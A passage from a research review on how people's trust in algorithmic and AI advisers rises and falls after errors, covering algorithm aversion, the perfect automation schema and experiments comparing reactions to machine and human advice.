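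The model predicted ratings fairly well. Guo and Yang gave it a person's ratings for the first ten trials and every tenth trial after that, along with the data from the other 38 people. Its typical error was about 7 points out of 100, compared with 10 for an adapted version of Lee and Moray's pasteurisation equation and 14 for another model. This is probably partly because the model's changes in trust shrink as the tally grows, so the hundredth outcome matters less than the first, whereas the rival models apply the same rule throughout. The result doesn't show that two weights are necessary, because Guo and Yang didn't compare their model with a version in which the weights were equal.

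After each trial, participants in the same experiment also reported how reliable they thought the drones were. These reports are much closer to probabilities than trust ratings are, so if the model still gave failures more weight when fitted to them, that would be stronger evidence of overreaction than the trust ratings provide.

### Differences between people

An average ratio of about 3 may describe few users. In the memory test, the standard deviation of participants' average fall in trust after an error was 4.2 to 4.6 points, about as large as the falls themselves, so some participants must have reacted far more strongly than others.

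Guo and Yang sorted their drone operators into three types. The trust of "Bayesian decision makers" followed the model closely, that of "oscillators" swung widely throughout, and "disbelievers" had little trust at any point. Four people reported very low trust almost all the time. We can learn little about them from an asymmetry ratio, since they had almost no trust to lose. The name "Bayesian" is also a little misleading, because the model that fitted these people's ratings can give failures extra weight, so a person of this type could still overreact to every error.

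In *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025) had 51 people supervise a group of simulated robots searching for 30 survivors. Their model uses one equation for trust when the robots are finding survivors faster than expected from their earlier record, and another when they are finding them more slowly. They classed 59.2% of participants as ambivalent (gaining and losing trust at roughly the same rate), 32.6% as pessimistic (quick to lose trust and slow to gain it) and 8.2% as optimistic (quick to gain trust and slow to lose it). If this is right, a minority of users could account for much of the average asymmetry between losing and gaining trust.

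The group labels are less reliable than the percentages make them seem. Williams and colleagues grouped people by how much of their existing trust carried over from one moment to the next, not by how strongly they reacted to the robots' performance. The ambivalent group was supposed to react symmetrically, but its fitted reaction to performance was about 2.7 times as strong when the robots were doing badly as when they were doing well. In the pessimistic group, the fitted reaction was negative, which taken alone would mean that better performance lowered trust. Participants could also change their rating only in steps of five points, so a person whose trust collapsed after one bad stretch had to report several decreases in a row, while a person whose trust rose slightly might not have reported it.

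## Business school forecasts and the discovery of algorithm aversion

The bets that Dietvorst and colleagues offered participants can show whether people's reactions to errors cost them money, which trust ratings can't. After watching a statistical model make forecasts, many participants bet on a human forecaster instead, even though the human's forecasts were worse. Dietvorst and colleagues called this behaviour algorithm aversion, which has become the usual term for reluctance to use algorithms of any kind.

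### Four groups and two tasks

In Study 1, 361 people acted as admissions officers at a business school. They saw eight facts about each applicant, such as a test score and essay quality, and predicted the real person's percentile rank among classmates. The ranking combined grades, the respect of fellow students, the prestige of the first employer and job success two years after graduation. The researchers told all participants that analysts had built a model from the records of hundreds of past students to make the same predictions.

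The researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. The first saw the model's forecasts for fifteen practice applicants, the second made its own forecasts, and the third did both. All three groups learned each applicant's true percentile. The fourth, a control group, skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their bonus on ten new applicants.

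The other studies varied this design. In Study 2, every participant saw both forecasters. In Study 4, the human forecaster was an earlier participant, so participants could not choose their own forecasts. Studies 3a and 3b used a different task, in which online workers ranked US states by the number of departing airline passengers. They had ten practice forecasts and one paid forecast, which earned $1 if exactly right and 15 cents less for each rank of error.

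| Study | People | Task | Model's average error | Human's average error | Bonus from model | Bonus from human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 361 | Admissions | 22.1 percentiles | 26.6 percentiles | $1.78 | $1.38 |
| 2 | 206 | Admissions | 22.6 percentiles | 28.6 percentiles | $1.77 | $1.09 |
| 3a | 410 | Airlines | 4.5 ranks | 8.9 ranks | $0.48 | $0.31 |
| 3b | 1,036 | Airlines | 4.3 ranks | 8.3 ranks | $0.49 | $0.30 |
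| 4 | 354 | Admissions | 22.0 percentiles | 26.6 percentiles | $1.79 | $1.38 |

The model forecast better than people in every study, but the admissions model was still not accurate. If the true percentiles were spread evenly from 0 to 100, someone who answered "50" every time would have an average error of about 25. The model barely beat that, and the participants did worse. Only about 18% of the model's forecasts in Study 1 fell within the five percentiles that earned a bonus, so a typical participant who watched fifteen of them saw about three hits and twelve misses, rather than one rare mistake by a reliable machine.

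The design also can't measure the basic asymmetry, because participants reacted to a whole track record and nobody rated the model after each forecast.

### Choosing the worse forecaster

According to Daniel Kluver's review of the paper, roughly 60–70% of people who had not seen the model's forecasts chose the model, compared with 20–40% of those who had. Seeing the human's forecasts did not significantly reduce the share choosing the human.

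The paper's significance tests allow a closer estimate of how much the choice changed. The table below compares people who saw both forecasters with people who never saw the model. The drops are approximate because the calculation assumes that about half of these participants chose the model overall.

| Study | Saw both forecasters | Of these, saw the model do better | Drop in share choosing the model | Drop among those who saw the model do better |
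|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 61 | 41 points | 33 points |
| 3a | 99 | 92 | 13 points | 10 points |
| 3b | 257 | 232 | 16 points | 12 points |
| 4 | 89 | 60 | 24 points | 17 points |

The effect was much larger in the admissions task than in the airline task. Around half of the airline participants still chose the model after seeing both forecasters. If 60–70% would have chosen it without seeing it perform, that is more than Kluver's range suggests.

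Across all five studies, 83% of the people who saw both forecasters saw the model do better. The share was about nine in ten in the airline task but only two in three in Studies 1 and 4. The other third in those two studies had watched the human do at least as well over fifteen applicants, which gave them some reason to bet on the human. Leaving such people out makes the drop smaller but does not remove it, although in Study 3a the remaining drop is not statistically significant (p = 0.11).

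People who had just watched the model outperform the human were less willing to bet on it than people who had seen nothing, which is the strongest sign of miscalibration in the paper. They should have been more willing, because the choice should depend only on which forecaster is better. Discovering that both are worse than expected is no reason to switch to the human. Choosing the human cost participants about 40 cents over ten forecasts in Study 1, or 22% of the bonus, and about 40% of a much smaller bonus in the airline task.

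### Expectations before and after

Seeing the model perform did correct some far too optimistic beliefs. In Studies 1 and 4, participants estimated how often each forecaster would come within five percentiles of the truth. The table compares the control group's estimates with those of participants who had seen only the forecaster in question. The actual rates are calculated from the average bonuses.

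| Forecaster | Expected by the control group | Expected after seeing the forecaster | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, model | 46.5% | 28.2% | 17.8% |
| Study 1, participant | 37.0% | 27.2% | 13.8% |
| Study 4, model | 52.9% | 37.5% | 17.9% |
| Study 4, earlier participant | 45.2% | 36.8% | 13.8% |

People who had watched the model still expected too much of it, so by this measure they had not overreacted to its errors. In Study 1, their estimate had moved 64% of the way from the control group's estimate to the truth, compared with 42% for people judging their own forecasts. In Study 4, the figures were 44% for the model and 27% for the other person. Participants therefore learned more from the model's record than from the human's, but their mistake seems to have been learning too little about the human. Ben, in the earlier example, made the same mistake when he forgave his human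 adviser too easily.

These beliefs can explain the choices of people who saw only the model. In Study 1, they expected it to be right 28.2% of the time and themselves 32.7% of the time, so betting on themselves made sense to them. They noticed that the model did badly but did not conclude that the task was hard and that they would probably do badly too.

The same explanation doesn't work for people who saw both forecasters. In Study 1, they expected the model to be right 36.7% of the time on average and themselves 31.6%. At those rates, choosing the model would have earned them about 51 cents more, yet most chose themselves. Participants gave these estimates after choosing, and averages can hide people who expected to be more accurate than the model, but a low opinion of the model alone seems unlikely to explain the choice.

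People did overreact when asked a different question, about the average size of the errors. In Study 3b, those who saw both forecasters thought the model's forecasts were off by 6.5 ranks on average, when the errors they had just seen averaged 4.4. They judged their own average error almost perfectly, at 8.3 ranks. The control group, which had seen neither forecaster's results, guessed 5.1 for the model, which was closer. In Study 3a, people who saw both forecasters also overestimated the model's error, by about two ranks. A few very high guesses may have pulled up these averages, but people did not similarly overestimate the error of the human forecasts.

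### Was the model judged more harshly than a person?

The paper concludes that people lose confidence in algorithms more quickly than in humans "after seeing them make the same mistake", but participants did not see the same mistakes from both. The human's errors were larger, and participants in the single-forecaster groups saw only one forecaster's record. Later experiments test this claim more directly by showing people identical errors from a human and a machine.

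Participants rated their confidence in each forecaster from 1 (none) to 5 (a lot). In Study 1, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 in the control group and 2.49 among people who had seen only the model. Participants' confidence in their own forecasts averaged 2.70 in the control group and 2.47 among people who had only made forecasts themselves, but this difference was not statistically significant.

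Study 4 offers a better comparison because the human forecaster was someone other than the participant. Confidence in the model was 0.44 lower among people who had seen only its forecasts than in the control group. The equivalent drop for the human was 0.32. The 0.12 difference between these drops is smaller than its standard error, which is roughly 0.15 given the spread of the ratings. Including the people who saw both forecasters changes the drops to 0.43 and 0.18. This is better evidence of a machine penalty, but it is still modest, and the model also started from a higher rating.

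Participants had a possible reason to be more forgiving of people. In all the studies that asked, they thought the human was better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. Past errors are a poorer guide to how an improving forecaster will do, so someone with this belief should give a person's errors less weight. But the belief was wrong in Study 2, where participants' average error was 29.1 percentiles in the practice round and still 28.6 in the paid round, after fifteen rounds of feedback.

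Confidence also explains only part of the choice. Most people who were equally confident in the two forecasters chose the human, especially if they had seen the model perform. In Study 2, participants who earned money for any forecast within 20 percentiles were less likely to choose the model than those with stricter payment rules. They were no less confident in the model, but they were more confident in themselves (3.20, compared with 2.67), presumably because their payment rule was easier to meet.

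### The appeal of a perfect forecast

Dietvorst and Bharti (2020), in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, proposed that people care more about the chance of a nearly perfect forecast than about the average error. They call the underlying attitude diminishing sensitivity to forecasting error, meaning that the difference between an exact forecast and one off by two seems larger than the difference between forecasts off by ten and twelve.

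People could prefer a worse forecaster if each additional unit of error bothers them less than the last. Suppose a person's displeasure at an error of size e is e to the power α, where α is between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5, errors of 1, 2 and 3 cause displeasure of 1, 1.41 and 1.73. A model that is always off by one causes an average displeasure of 1. A human who is exactly right half the time and off by three the other half has a larger average error, 1.5, but causes an average displeasure of only 0.87. This person would choose the human even knowing that the model was more accurate on average.

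Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* describes a set of experiments in which participants chose between their own forecasts and those of an algorithm that always followed the best possible strategy. When the researchers made the outcomes less predictable, everyone's chance of a perfect forecast fell, including the algorithm's. More participants then chose their own forecasts because they thought these were more likely to be perfect, even when they recognised that the algorithm was better on average.

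Dietvorst (2025), in *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions*, tested the idea in sixteen further studies. In one, participants rated on a nine-point scale how happy they would be with predictions of the number of spotted petals on a flower. Being off by one petal instead of exactly right lowered happiness by 2.30 points, while each additional petal of error lowered it by at most 0.95. For predictions of a die roll, the first point of error lowered happiness by 5.25 points and each additional one by 0.20 or less.

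If users of AI systems react in this way, what counts as an error matters a great deal. A model that is always slightly wrong has a low average error, but someone who thinks mainly in terms of right and wrong will see it fail every time. That person would see a more erratic model with the same average error succeed some of the time.

Dietvorst compared two models with different patterns of error. Participants predicted the output of a "number machine" from three inputs, and after each of twenty trials saw their own prediction, a model's prediction and the right answer. Half the participants saw a model that was always off by one, and the rest saw a model that was exactly right half the time and off by two the other half. Relying on either model would earn an average bonus of $0.90 on one paid prediction. Of the participants who saw the model that was always off by one, 36% chose it over their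 own predictions, compared with 51% of those who saw the model that was sometimes exact.

Almost everyone would have done better with either model. Participants' own predictions were off by 1.77 on average in the practice trials, and only 11 of 501 people beat the model. The preference for exact predictions can explain the 15-point difference between the groups, but not why nearly half of participants still chose their own predictions over those of a model that was exactly right half the time.

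The size of errors matters too. In another of Dietvorst's studies, participants chose between a model that was always off by one and a model that was exactly right in two trials out of ten but off by four or eight in the rest. Ninety-two percent chose the first model, even though it was never exactly right.

### Does the explanation fit the original experiment?

The 2015 data don't fit this explanation well. The airline model was exactly right for 12% of states and participants for 4%, so someone who cared only about perfect forecasts should also have chosen the model. Participants seemed to know this, because in every group in Study 3b, the average participant thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast.

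Dietvorst and colleagues also looked only at the 795 people in that study who thought the model was more likely than they were to be perfect. Among them, 63% of those who had not seen the model's forecasts chose it, compared with 55% of those who had. That gap is about half the 16-point drop in the earlier table, so beliefs about perfection might explain part of the effect. The comparison is rough because seeing the model's forecasts also affected who was in this subset.

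A related explanation fits these results better. Chicago Booth, describing other research by Dietvorst, reports that people treat human judgement as the default and ask whether an algorithm can meet a performance target, when they should ask whether it would do better than the human. In one study, participants who learned that the algorithm usually missed their target stuck with human forecasts, even though they believed the algorithm would do better.

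The control group in Study 3b expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right. People who had seen it forecast expected about 15, and it actually got 6. If participants wanted near perfection, they would see that the model fell far short and return to their default, the human forecaster, without asking whether the human was any better. This would explain why people abandoned a model they had just seen outperform the human, and why those with equal confidence in both tended to choose the human. It would also mean that the error matters less than the standard people hold the model to, so the same average error might not reduce trust in a model from which they expected little.

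*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a follow-up by the three researchers who wrote the 2015 paper, found that people were more likely to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, and that the size of the adjustment allowed made little difference. This suggests that control matters as well. A very small adjustment can hardly improve accuracy, so doubts about accuracy can't be the only reason people reject the algorithm.

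### Replications

The original team ran the clearest direct replication, Study 3b. They disclosed that some similar studies before Study 3a had produced weaker results, and that they repeated 3a with a much larger sample to check that its findings were not due to chance. The drop in people choosing the model after seeing both forecasters was only just significant in Study 3a (p = 0.03) but clearly significant in Study 3b (p < 0.001). The effect therefore seems real in the airline task, but the average of the published studies probably overstates its size because it excludes the weaker studies.

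A replication by the same team also can't show whether the result depends on features the two tasks share. *Reproducing the original findings*, a guide for people planning replications, uses Study 3b as its worked example, but it reanalyses the original data. Reanalysis can reveal calculation errors, but not whether new participants would behave the same way.

Dietvorst's number machine experiment is closer to the original study because its participants saw both forecasters before making a paid choice, as some of the original participants did. When the model was always off by one, 64% chose their own predictions, which were worse. This repeats the finding that people reject a model even after seeing it forecast better. But the experiment had no group that had never seen the model, so it can't show that seeing the errors caused the rejection. Field data on insulin doses give some reason to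 doubt that it did.

People also reject better algorithms without seeing any errors. In *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023) told students that an algorithm had a 70% chance of performing a service successfully and a human expert had 60%. Students earned €4 if the service they chose succeeded. The service might be driving, reading medical scans or choosing recipes, but the odds and the payment were always the same. The more serious the possible consequences, the more often students chose the human.

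The type of task may also help explain why seeing the model had a larger effect for admissions than for airlines. An analysis of 163 studies, described by MIT Sloan (2025), found that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a human and the task does not require attention to the individual. Participants in the 2015 studies thought people were better than the model at treating each student individually, but did not think so about states. But the airline model also had a much larger advantage over the human, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered.

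Researchers now use "algorithm aversion" in several senses. Filiz and colleagues use it only for cases in which a person knows that the algorithm is better and rejects it anyway. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) also includes "softer" forms, in which people prefer humans without clear evidence about who performs better. Dietvorst and colleagues' experiment is poor evidence for a general dislike of algorithms, because most participants who had not seen the model's forecasts were willing to bet on the model.

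## The same bad advice from a computer and from a person

In the study by Dietvorst and colleagues, the person and the model made different mistakes, so participants' choices after seeing a full track record can't show whether people forgive a person more readily than a machine for the same mistake. Prahl and Van Swol (2017), in *Understanding algorithm aversion*, looked at how people reacted to one piece of bad advice. Their participants made fourteen forecasts about scheduling hospital operating rooms, an unfamiliar task. In half of the conditions, the advice came from an "advanced computer system", and in the other half it came from a person experienced in managing operating rooms. In both halves, the advice on the seventh forecast was bad.

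People did not generally use the person's advice more than the computer's. After the error, use of the computer's advice fell significantly more than use of the person's. *Humans less likely to return to an automated advisor* (2016), a press summary of the experiment, reports that participants "rapidly abandoned" the computer. The significant difference between the two drops doesn't imply that, because both drops could have been moderate.

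Participants also said they had much more in common with the human adviser, even though they had no relationship with either one. They may have forgiven the person partly because he or she seemed similar to them.

### The perfect automation schema

The usual explanation for a result like this is the perfect automation schema, which Dzindolet, Madhavan, Wiegmann and others developed in the 2000s. On this account, people expect a machine to be consistent and nearly perfect, and a person to be adaptable but fallible. They should therefore follow the machine more at first and be more surprised when it makes an error. They should also think the machine's error is more likely to happen again, because they assume that a program will repeat its mistake and that a person will learn from it.

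*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes a questionnaire that separately measures high expectations of automation's performance and the all-or-none belief that automation either works perfectly or doesn't work at all. The correlation between the two was low, and only the all-or-none belief significantly predicted how far trust fell after an error.

The Bayesian benchmark may explain why. Suppose a user expects a computer to be right 95% of the time and a person 80% of the time, and each expectation is based on the equivalent of nine observations.

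| Adviser | Expected reliability | Rise after a success | Fall after an error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 95% | 0.5 points | 9.5 points | 19 |
| Person | 80% | 2.0 points | 8.0 points | 4 |

The asymmetry ratio is almost five times as high for the computer, but the falls differ by only 1.5 points. Most of the difference between the ratios comes from the successes, which add less to a belief that is already high. An experiment that compares only the two falls would therefore barely detect a difference in expectations. All-or-none thinking would be much easier to detect, because it produces a much larger fall. The user in the earlier example who thought that any error meant a broken machine lost almost fifty points at once.

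The schema predicts the larger fall that Prahl and Van Swol found after the error, but it also predicts that people will use the computer more before the error, and the people in their study did not.

### When one adviser replaces another

Prahl (2018), in *Mortal Versus Machine*, reports a later experiment that makes the machine penalty look less general. The 308 online participants in the analysis made twenty forecasts for a hospital, such as what share of its latex gloves should be in the smaller sizes. Their adviser was either a computer program or an experienced doctor. After ten forecasts, a new adviser of either the same kind or the other kind took over.

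The survey software set each piece of advice to be a fixed percentage better or worse than the participant's own estimate, so no one could get a better adviser than anyone else through luck or skill. The new adviser gave good advice five times and bad advice the sixth. Participants then saw that the bad advice was worse than their own estimate, and what their final error had supposedly cost the hospital. The table compares the weight they gave the next piece of advice with the average weight they gave the previous six.

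| New adviser | Previous adviser | Fall in weight of advice |
|---|---|---|
| Computer | Person | 0.274 |
| Computer | Computer | 0.114 |
| Person | Computer | 0.076 |
| Person | Person | 0.203 |

A computer lost significantly more if it had replaced a person than if it had replaced another computer (t = 2.72, p = 0.007). A person, however, lost less after replacing a computer than after replacing another person (t = 1.98, p = 0.049).

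Prahl made these comparisons within each kind of adviser, but the same averages also allow a comparison between computers and people. The computer clearly lost more than the person only among participants who had just switched from one kind of adviser to the other, where the gap was 0.20, or about three standard errors. Among participants whose two advisers were of the same kind, the person lost 0.09 more, a gap small enough to be chance. Averaged over all four groups, the computer lost about 0.05 more, with a standard error of 0.04.

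Prahl suggests a contrast effect, in which working with a fallible person first makes people more aware that they expect a computer to be perfect. He also considers that people who moved from one computer to another may already have stopped expecting perfection, because the first computer had been unreliable too. That would explain the results for computer advisers but not for human advisers. People who had already seen one human adviser fail should have been less surprised when a second one did, yet the second lost more trust than a human who had replaced a computer.

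The penalty was also short-lived. Calculated from the published averages, the weight participants gave to a computer that had replaced a person fell from about 0.61 to 0.33 straight after the error, so they still moved about a third of the way towards its advice. Over the next three forecasts, the weight was only about 0.09 below its earlier level, even though the computer made a second mistake in that period. If participants in the first experiment behaved similarly, they did not stop using the computer's advice.

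Participants whose human adviser was replaced by a computer rated the computer's advice as lower in quality than the person's. But in the first three forecasts after the switch, they gave the computer's advice more weight (0.54) than participants whose computer was replaced by a person gave the person's advice (0.44). None of the ratings of advice quality or emotion significantly predicted how much people used the advice.

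### A severe error at the start

Leffrang and colleagues asked what happens when an adviser fails straight away and is reliable from then on. Participants played the manager of a flood protection organisation and decided how high to stack sandbags beside a river. They began with 30,000 tokens, worth £2, and lost 50 for every centimetre the wall was too high or too low. In each of ten rounds they forecast the water level, saw the adviser's forecast, and could then revise their own. One group was told the adviser was "an algorithm" and the other "an expert", but both saw the same forecasts.

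The first piece of advice was bad, and people who followed it lost 30% of the tokens, which corresponds to a miss of about 1.8 metres. The other nine pieces were good. The analysis covers 87 people, 42 advised by the algorithm and 45 by the expert.

The schema predicts that the weight participants give to advice will drop more for the algorithm than for the expert between rounds 1 and 2. The estimated difference was almost zero, with the change in weight 0.007 more favourable to the algorithm (standard error 0.137). After the researchers adjusted for what participants had expected of their adviser, the algorithm lost 0.076 more weight than the expert (standard error 0.132). Neither difference was close to statistical significance.

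This is weak evidence against a machine penalty, because the experiment was too small to rule one out. The 95% interval around the first estimate runs from an extra fall of about 0.27 for the algorithm to an extra fall of about 0.28 for the expert, which is wide given that the average weight of advice across the experiment was only 0.36. Even at the lenient 10% significance level that the researchers used for planning, the experiment had a four-in-five chance of detecting an extra fall only if the true difference was at least about 0.34. It would probably have missed a difference of 0.20, the size of the gap between Prahl's two groups that switched advisers. The researchers' formula may also have hidden part of the reaction, because it counts moves away from the advice as moves towards it.

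The design also gave the schema little chance to have an effect. Participants saw the error before any good forecasts, so it didn't interrupt a run of successes. The screen showed the adviser's average error over the previous 34 periods, which gave people a reason to treat one terrible forecast as an exception. In the questionnaire before the first round, participants rated the algorithm and the expert about equally. If people don't expect more of the algorithm, the schema gives no reason for them to be more disappointed when it errs.

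People then increased their use of the algorithm's advice faster than their use of the expert's. Between rounds 2 and 10, the weight they gave it rose by 0.28 more (standard error 0.15, p < 0.10), or by 0.32 more after the adjustment for expectations (p < 0.05). Leffrang and colleagues had predicted a quicker recovery for the algorithm because they expected people to forget the early failure and return to their high opinion of it. Since opinions of the algorithm had not been higher to begin with, they suggest instead that good forecasts overcame some initial scepticism. The finding is fragile because it rests on 76 people and compares two single rounds, and the 95% interval for the unadjusted estimate just includes zero.

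### Obvious errors about loans, X-rays and chemicals

Researchers in Berlin ran three larger experiments online between November 2020 and April 2021, with the error placed late in the session. In each experiment, participants made ten decisions with help from an AI, a conventional decision support program or an experienced colleague. The researchers described each source as more than 90% reliable. Half the participants received only correct recommendations, while the other half received one obviously wrong recommendation on the seventh decision.

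In the loan task, the adviser recommended a full loan for someone with no job and large debts. In the X-ray task, participants estimated what percentage of a simulated scan was bright enough to be possibly malignant, and the adviser answered 8% when the true figure was 59%. The third task used the same percentages, but participants judged how much of a container at a chemical plant was reactive. Everyone rated their trust from 0 to 100 after the tenth trial.

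| Task | People | Trust in colleague | Trust in AI | Trust in conventional program | Did the error lower trust? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 281 | 84.7 | 76.4 | 78.3 | By 3.8 points, not quite significant (p = 0.053) |
| X-rays | 268 | 82.6 | 65.7 | 69.6 | Yes (p = 0.011) |
| Chemical plant | 274 | 78.8 | 66.8 | 67.1 | Yes (p < 0.016) |

The researchers found that trust in the machines didn't fall significantly more than trust in the colleague in any of the three tasks. Participants generally preferred the colleague, whether or not the adviser had made a mistake. The researchers called this an imperfect automation schema, since people seemed to expect less of machines from the start. But participants didn't dislike machines in general, and were more willing to have their own loan application assessed by either program than by a person.

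These experiments make it unlikely that trust collapses only when the adviser is a machine, but they could easily have missed an extra loss of three or four points for machines. The published averages and test statistics imply that trust ratings within a group had a standard deviation of roughly 16 to 22 points. With about 45 people in each of the six groups, to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference, trust in the two kinds of machine together would have had to fall about 12 points more than trust in the colleague in the loan task, and 15 or 16 points more in the other two. The average fall in the loan task was under four points. Pooling all 823 people would lower the detectable difference to about eight points.

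Participants gave their ratings after three further correct recommendations, so the falls show how much trust was still missing by then, not how much they lost right after the error. The researchers also excluded 77 people who had followed the wrong recommendation exactly, since they may not have been paying attention. But these people may equally have been the ones who trusted their adviser most. Nobody in the groups that saw no error could be excluded for this reason, so the exclusions may have made the error look more damaging than it was.

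The loan task also recorded how far people departed from the recommendations. Those who had seen the error departed further, and it made no difference whether the adviser was a computer or a person. But the measure covered all ten trials, including the one on which the advice was wrong, so some of the extra departure was a correct response to a bad recommendation.

Rieger, Kugler and colleagues (2024), in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, returned to a simulated X-ray task and followed each participant through a period of perfect advice, a period with failures and a second perfect period. This is a better way to study a fall in trust because it compares people with themselves. Trust rose, fell and recovered as expected, and people forgave failures by an AI, a human expert and a human novice equally. But they trusted the expert most, the AI less and the novice least. Whether a study finds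 that people trust machines more or less than humans would therefore depend on whether it compares the AI with a novice or an expert.

*Trust in hybrid human-automated decision-support* (2023) looked at a moral failing instead of an inaccurate answer. In its experiments on personnel decisions, some participants saw a preselection made up mostly of men, a sign of possible bias. Participants trusted fully automated decisions less overall, but their reaction to the apparent bias did not depend on whether a person or a machine had provided the support.

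### Why the results differ

| Experiment | When the advice was bad | What the researchers measured | Who lost more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prahl and Van Swol | 7th of 14 forecasts | Use of advice | Computer |
| Prahl | 6th and 8th forecasts with a new adviser | Use of advice | Computer, but only after a switch between kinds |
| Leffrang and colleagues | 1st of 10 forecasts | Use of advice | No detectable difference |
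| Berlin experiments | 7th of 10 decisions | Trust at the end | No detectable difference |
| Rieger and colleagues | Middle period of three | Trust and behaviour | No detectable difference |

Timing could explain why the flood experiment came out differently from the first one, since an adviser that fails immediately has no good record yet. It can't explain the Berlin results, because the error there came on the seventh trial, as it did in the operating-room experiment. The human adviser's expertise can't explain them either, because Prahl and Van Swol also described their human adviser as experienced.

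A participant who trusted a bad operating-room forecast could end up with a worse answer, but the mistakes in Berlin were meant to be obvious, and the analysis left out everyone who had accepted them in full. In Yang and colleagues' memory test, trust fell further when people followed bad advice than when they rejected it. So if people find it especially annoying to be misled by a machine, the Berlin experiments would have missed it. The flood experiment is weak evidence against this, because it had so few participants. Its bad forecast was expensive to follow, yet trust in the algorithm fell no more than trust in the expert.

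Another possibility is that trust falls equally for both advisers but affects reliance more when the adviser is a machine. *The dynamics of trust* found in two early experiments on process control that people handed over more tasks to partners they trusted more, whether automated or human, but that the relationship was weaker for human partners. The same ten-point loss of trust could then lead someone to take more work away from a machine than from a colleague. This would reconcile the drop in use of the computer's advice in the operating-room experiment with the similar losses of trust in Berlin. It fits less well with the results of Rieger and colleagues, who measured behaviour as well as trust and found no difference in forgiveness.

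Chance may also explain some of the conflict. The operating-room result is a single significant difference, and Prahl's experiment, which used a similar task, did not reproduce it among people whose adviser was replaced by another of the same kind. Nearly all these results would be compatible with a modest machine penalty, around 0.05 in weight of advice, or with no penalty.

In *Trust Dynamics in Financial Decision Making*, Kim and Park (2024) had 157 people make thirty forecasts of a stock price, giving them identical advice that supposedly came from either an AI or a human expert. Initial trust in the two sources was similar. At the seventeenth forecast the price jumped, either for one period or permanently. After the jump, the weight people gave to advice fell more for the human expert than for the AI, and more when the jump was permanent.

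Kim and Park suggest that people blame an expert for failing to adapt, but attribute an AI's failure to the limits of the system. If people think, as the schema assumes, that a person can learn from a mistake and a machine can't, they have a reason to forgive the person's first error, but also to be harsher if the person keeps making it. Whether they penalize the person or the AI more might then depend on how many errors they see in a row, which an experiment with one bad forecast can't test.

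## A wrong recommendation from an AI adviser

Participants in the flood and Berlin experiments did not seem to initially expect more of a machine than of a person. But other researchers have found that people are more willing at first to follow an algorithm than a person, so their reliance on the algorithm can fall further after an error.

### The head start

Logg and colleagues call this preference algorithm appreciation. Their participants guessed someone's weight from a photograph, the chart positions of songs, and how much a stranger would like a possible date. Within each task, only the stated source of the advice differed between groups.

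| Task | People | Weight given to an algorithm's advice | Weight given to other people's advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body weight | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Song rankings | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Romantic attraction | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.12 |

Other researchers expected a different result. A group of 119 academics predicted, on average, that participants in the dating task would give human advice 0.14 more weight than the algorithm's.

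The initial preference for the algorithm's advice has limits. The human advice in these tasks came from ordinary participants rather than experts. The preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and professional forecasters relied on the algorithm less than other people did.

If people initially give an algorithm more weight than a person, the algorithm can lose more influence after an error even if people are equally tolerant of both. Suppose that one error halves the weight people give to either source in the body weight task. The algorithm drops from 0.45 to 0.225 and the human source from 0.30 to 0.15, so the algorithm loses 0.075 more but still has more influence. If the error instead brought both sources down to the same level, the algorithm would lose 0.15 more. In either case, a researcher who compared only the two drops could wrongly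 conclude that people judge algorithms more harshly.

### One bad fund recommendation

Han and Ko (2025), in *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, tested whether people initially trust an AI adviser more than human experts and whether that trust falls after an error. In the first experiment, 189 South Korean adults who had invested in funds read the same recommendation from either an AI "robo-advisor" or certified financial experts with over ten years' experience. Initial trust was higher for the AI, averaging 4.79 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4.44 for the experts.

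In the second experiment, 294 participants received three rounds of advice. Half had an AI adviser and half had a human one. Everyone received good advice in the first round. In the second, about a third received good advice again, while the others learned that the recommended fund had lost money and that they needed to rethink their plan to save for medical school fees.

Participants were randomly assigned to see a success or an error in the second round. The groups trusted the AI almost equally beforehand, so the rise and fall in trust started from about the same level.

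Trust averaged about 4.5 before the error. Han and Ko estimate that the error left trust 0.95 points lower among people who saw it than among people who didn't (95% interval 0.72 to 1.17). Some of that gap may come from rising trust among people who kept receiving good advice, whose average went from 4.60 after the first round to 4.88 after the third. Depending on how much of this rise had happened by the second round, trust after the error was between 3.6 and 3.9. The fall was therefore at least 0.67 points and the rise at most 0.28, so the asymmetry ratio is at least 2.4.

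These averages combine the AI and human advisers. The error's effect on trust did not differ significantly between the two (F = 1.66), and neither did its effect on satisfaction or on willingness to keep using the adviser. These results do not support the claim in the paper's abstract that trust in AI has "heightened error sensitivity" and follows different patterns from trust between people. Participants trusted the AI somewhat more than the human overall.

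The experiment could still have missed a moderate extra fall in trust for the AI. Judging by the width of the interval above, the difference between the two falls would have a standard error of roughly 0.23 points. The experiment had at least an 80% chance of detecting an extra fall only if it was about 0.64 points or more, which is two-thirds of the whole effect.

The AI's head start in trust should by itself produce a much smaller difference. If the trust scale ran from 0% to 100%, the ratings in the first experiment would be 63% for the AI and 57% for the experts, so under the benchmark the AI should lose about 10% more trust than the experts. That extra loss is less than a tenth of a point here, and an experiment would need far more people to detect it.

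It is harder to say whether participants overreacted, because a fund can lose money even after sound advice. If participants expected a recommended fund to do well 60% of the time, the benchmark ratio would be 1.5. A ratio of 2.4 would be right for someone who expected a good result 71% of the time, which is optimistic for an investment but not absurd after a good first round. The participants had no money at stake, and nobody asked them for a probability.

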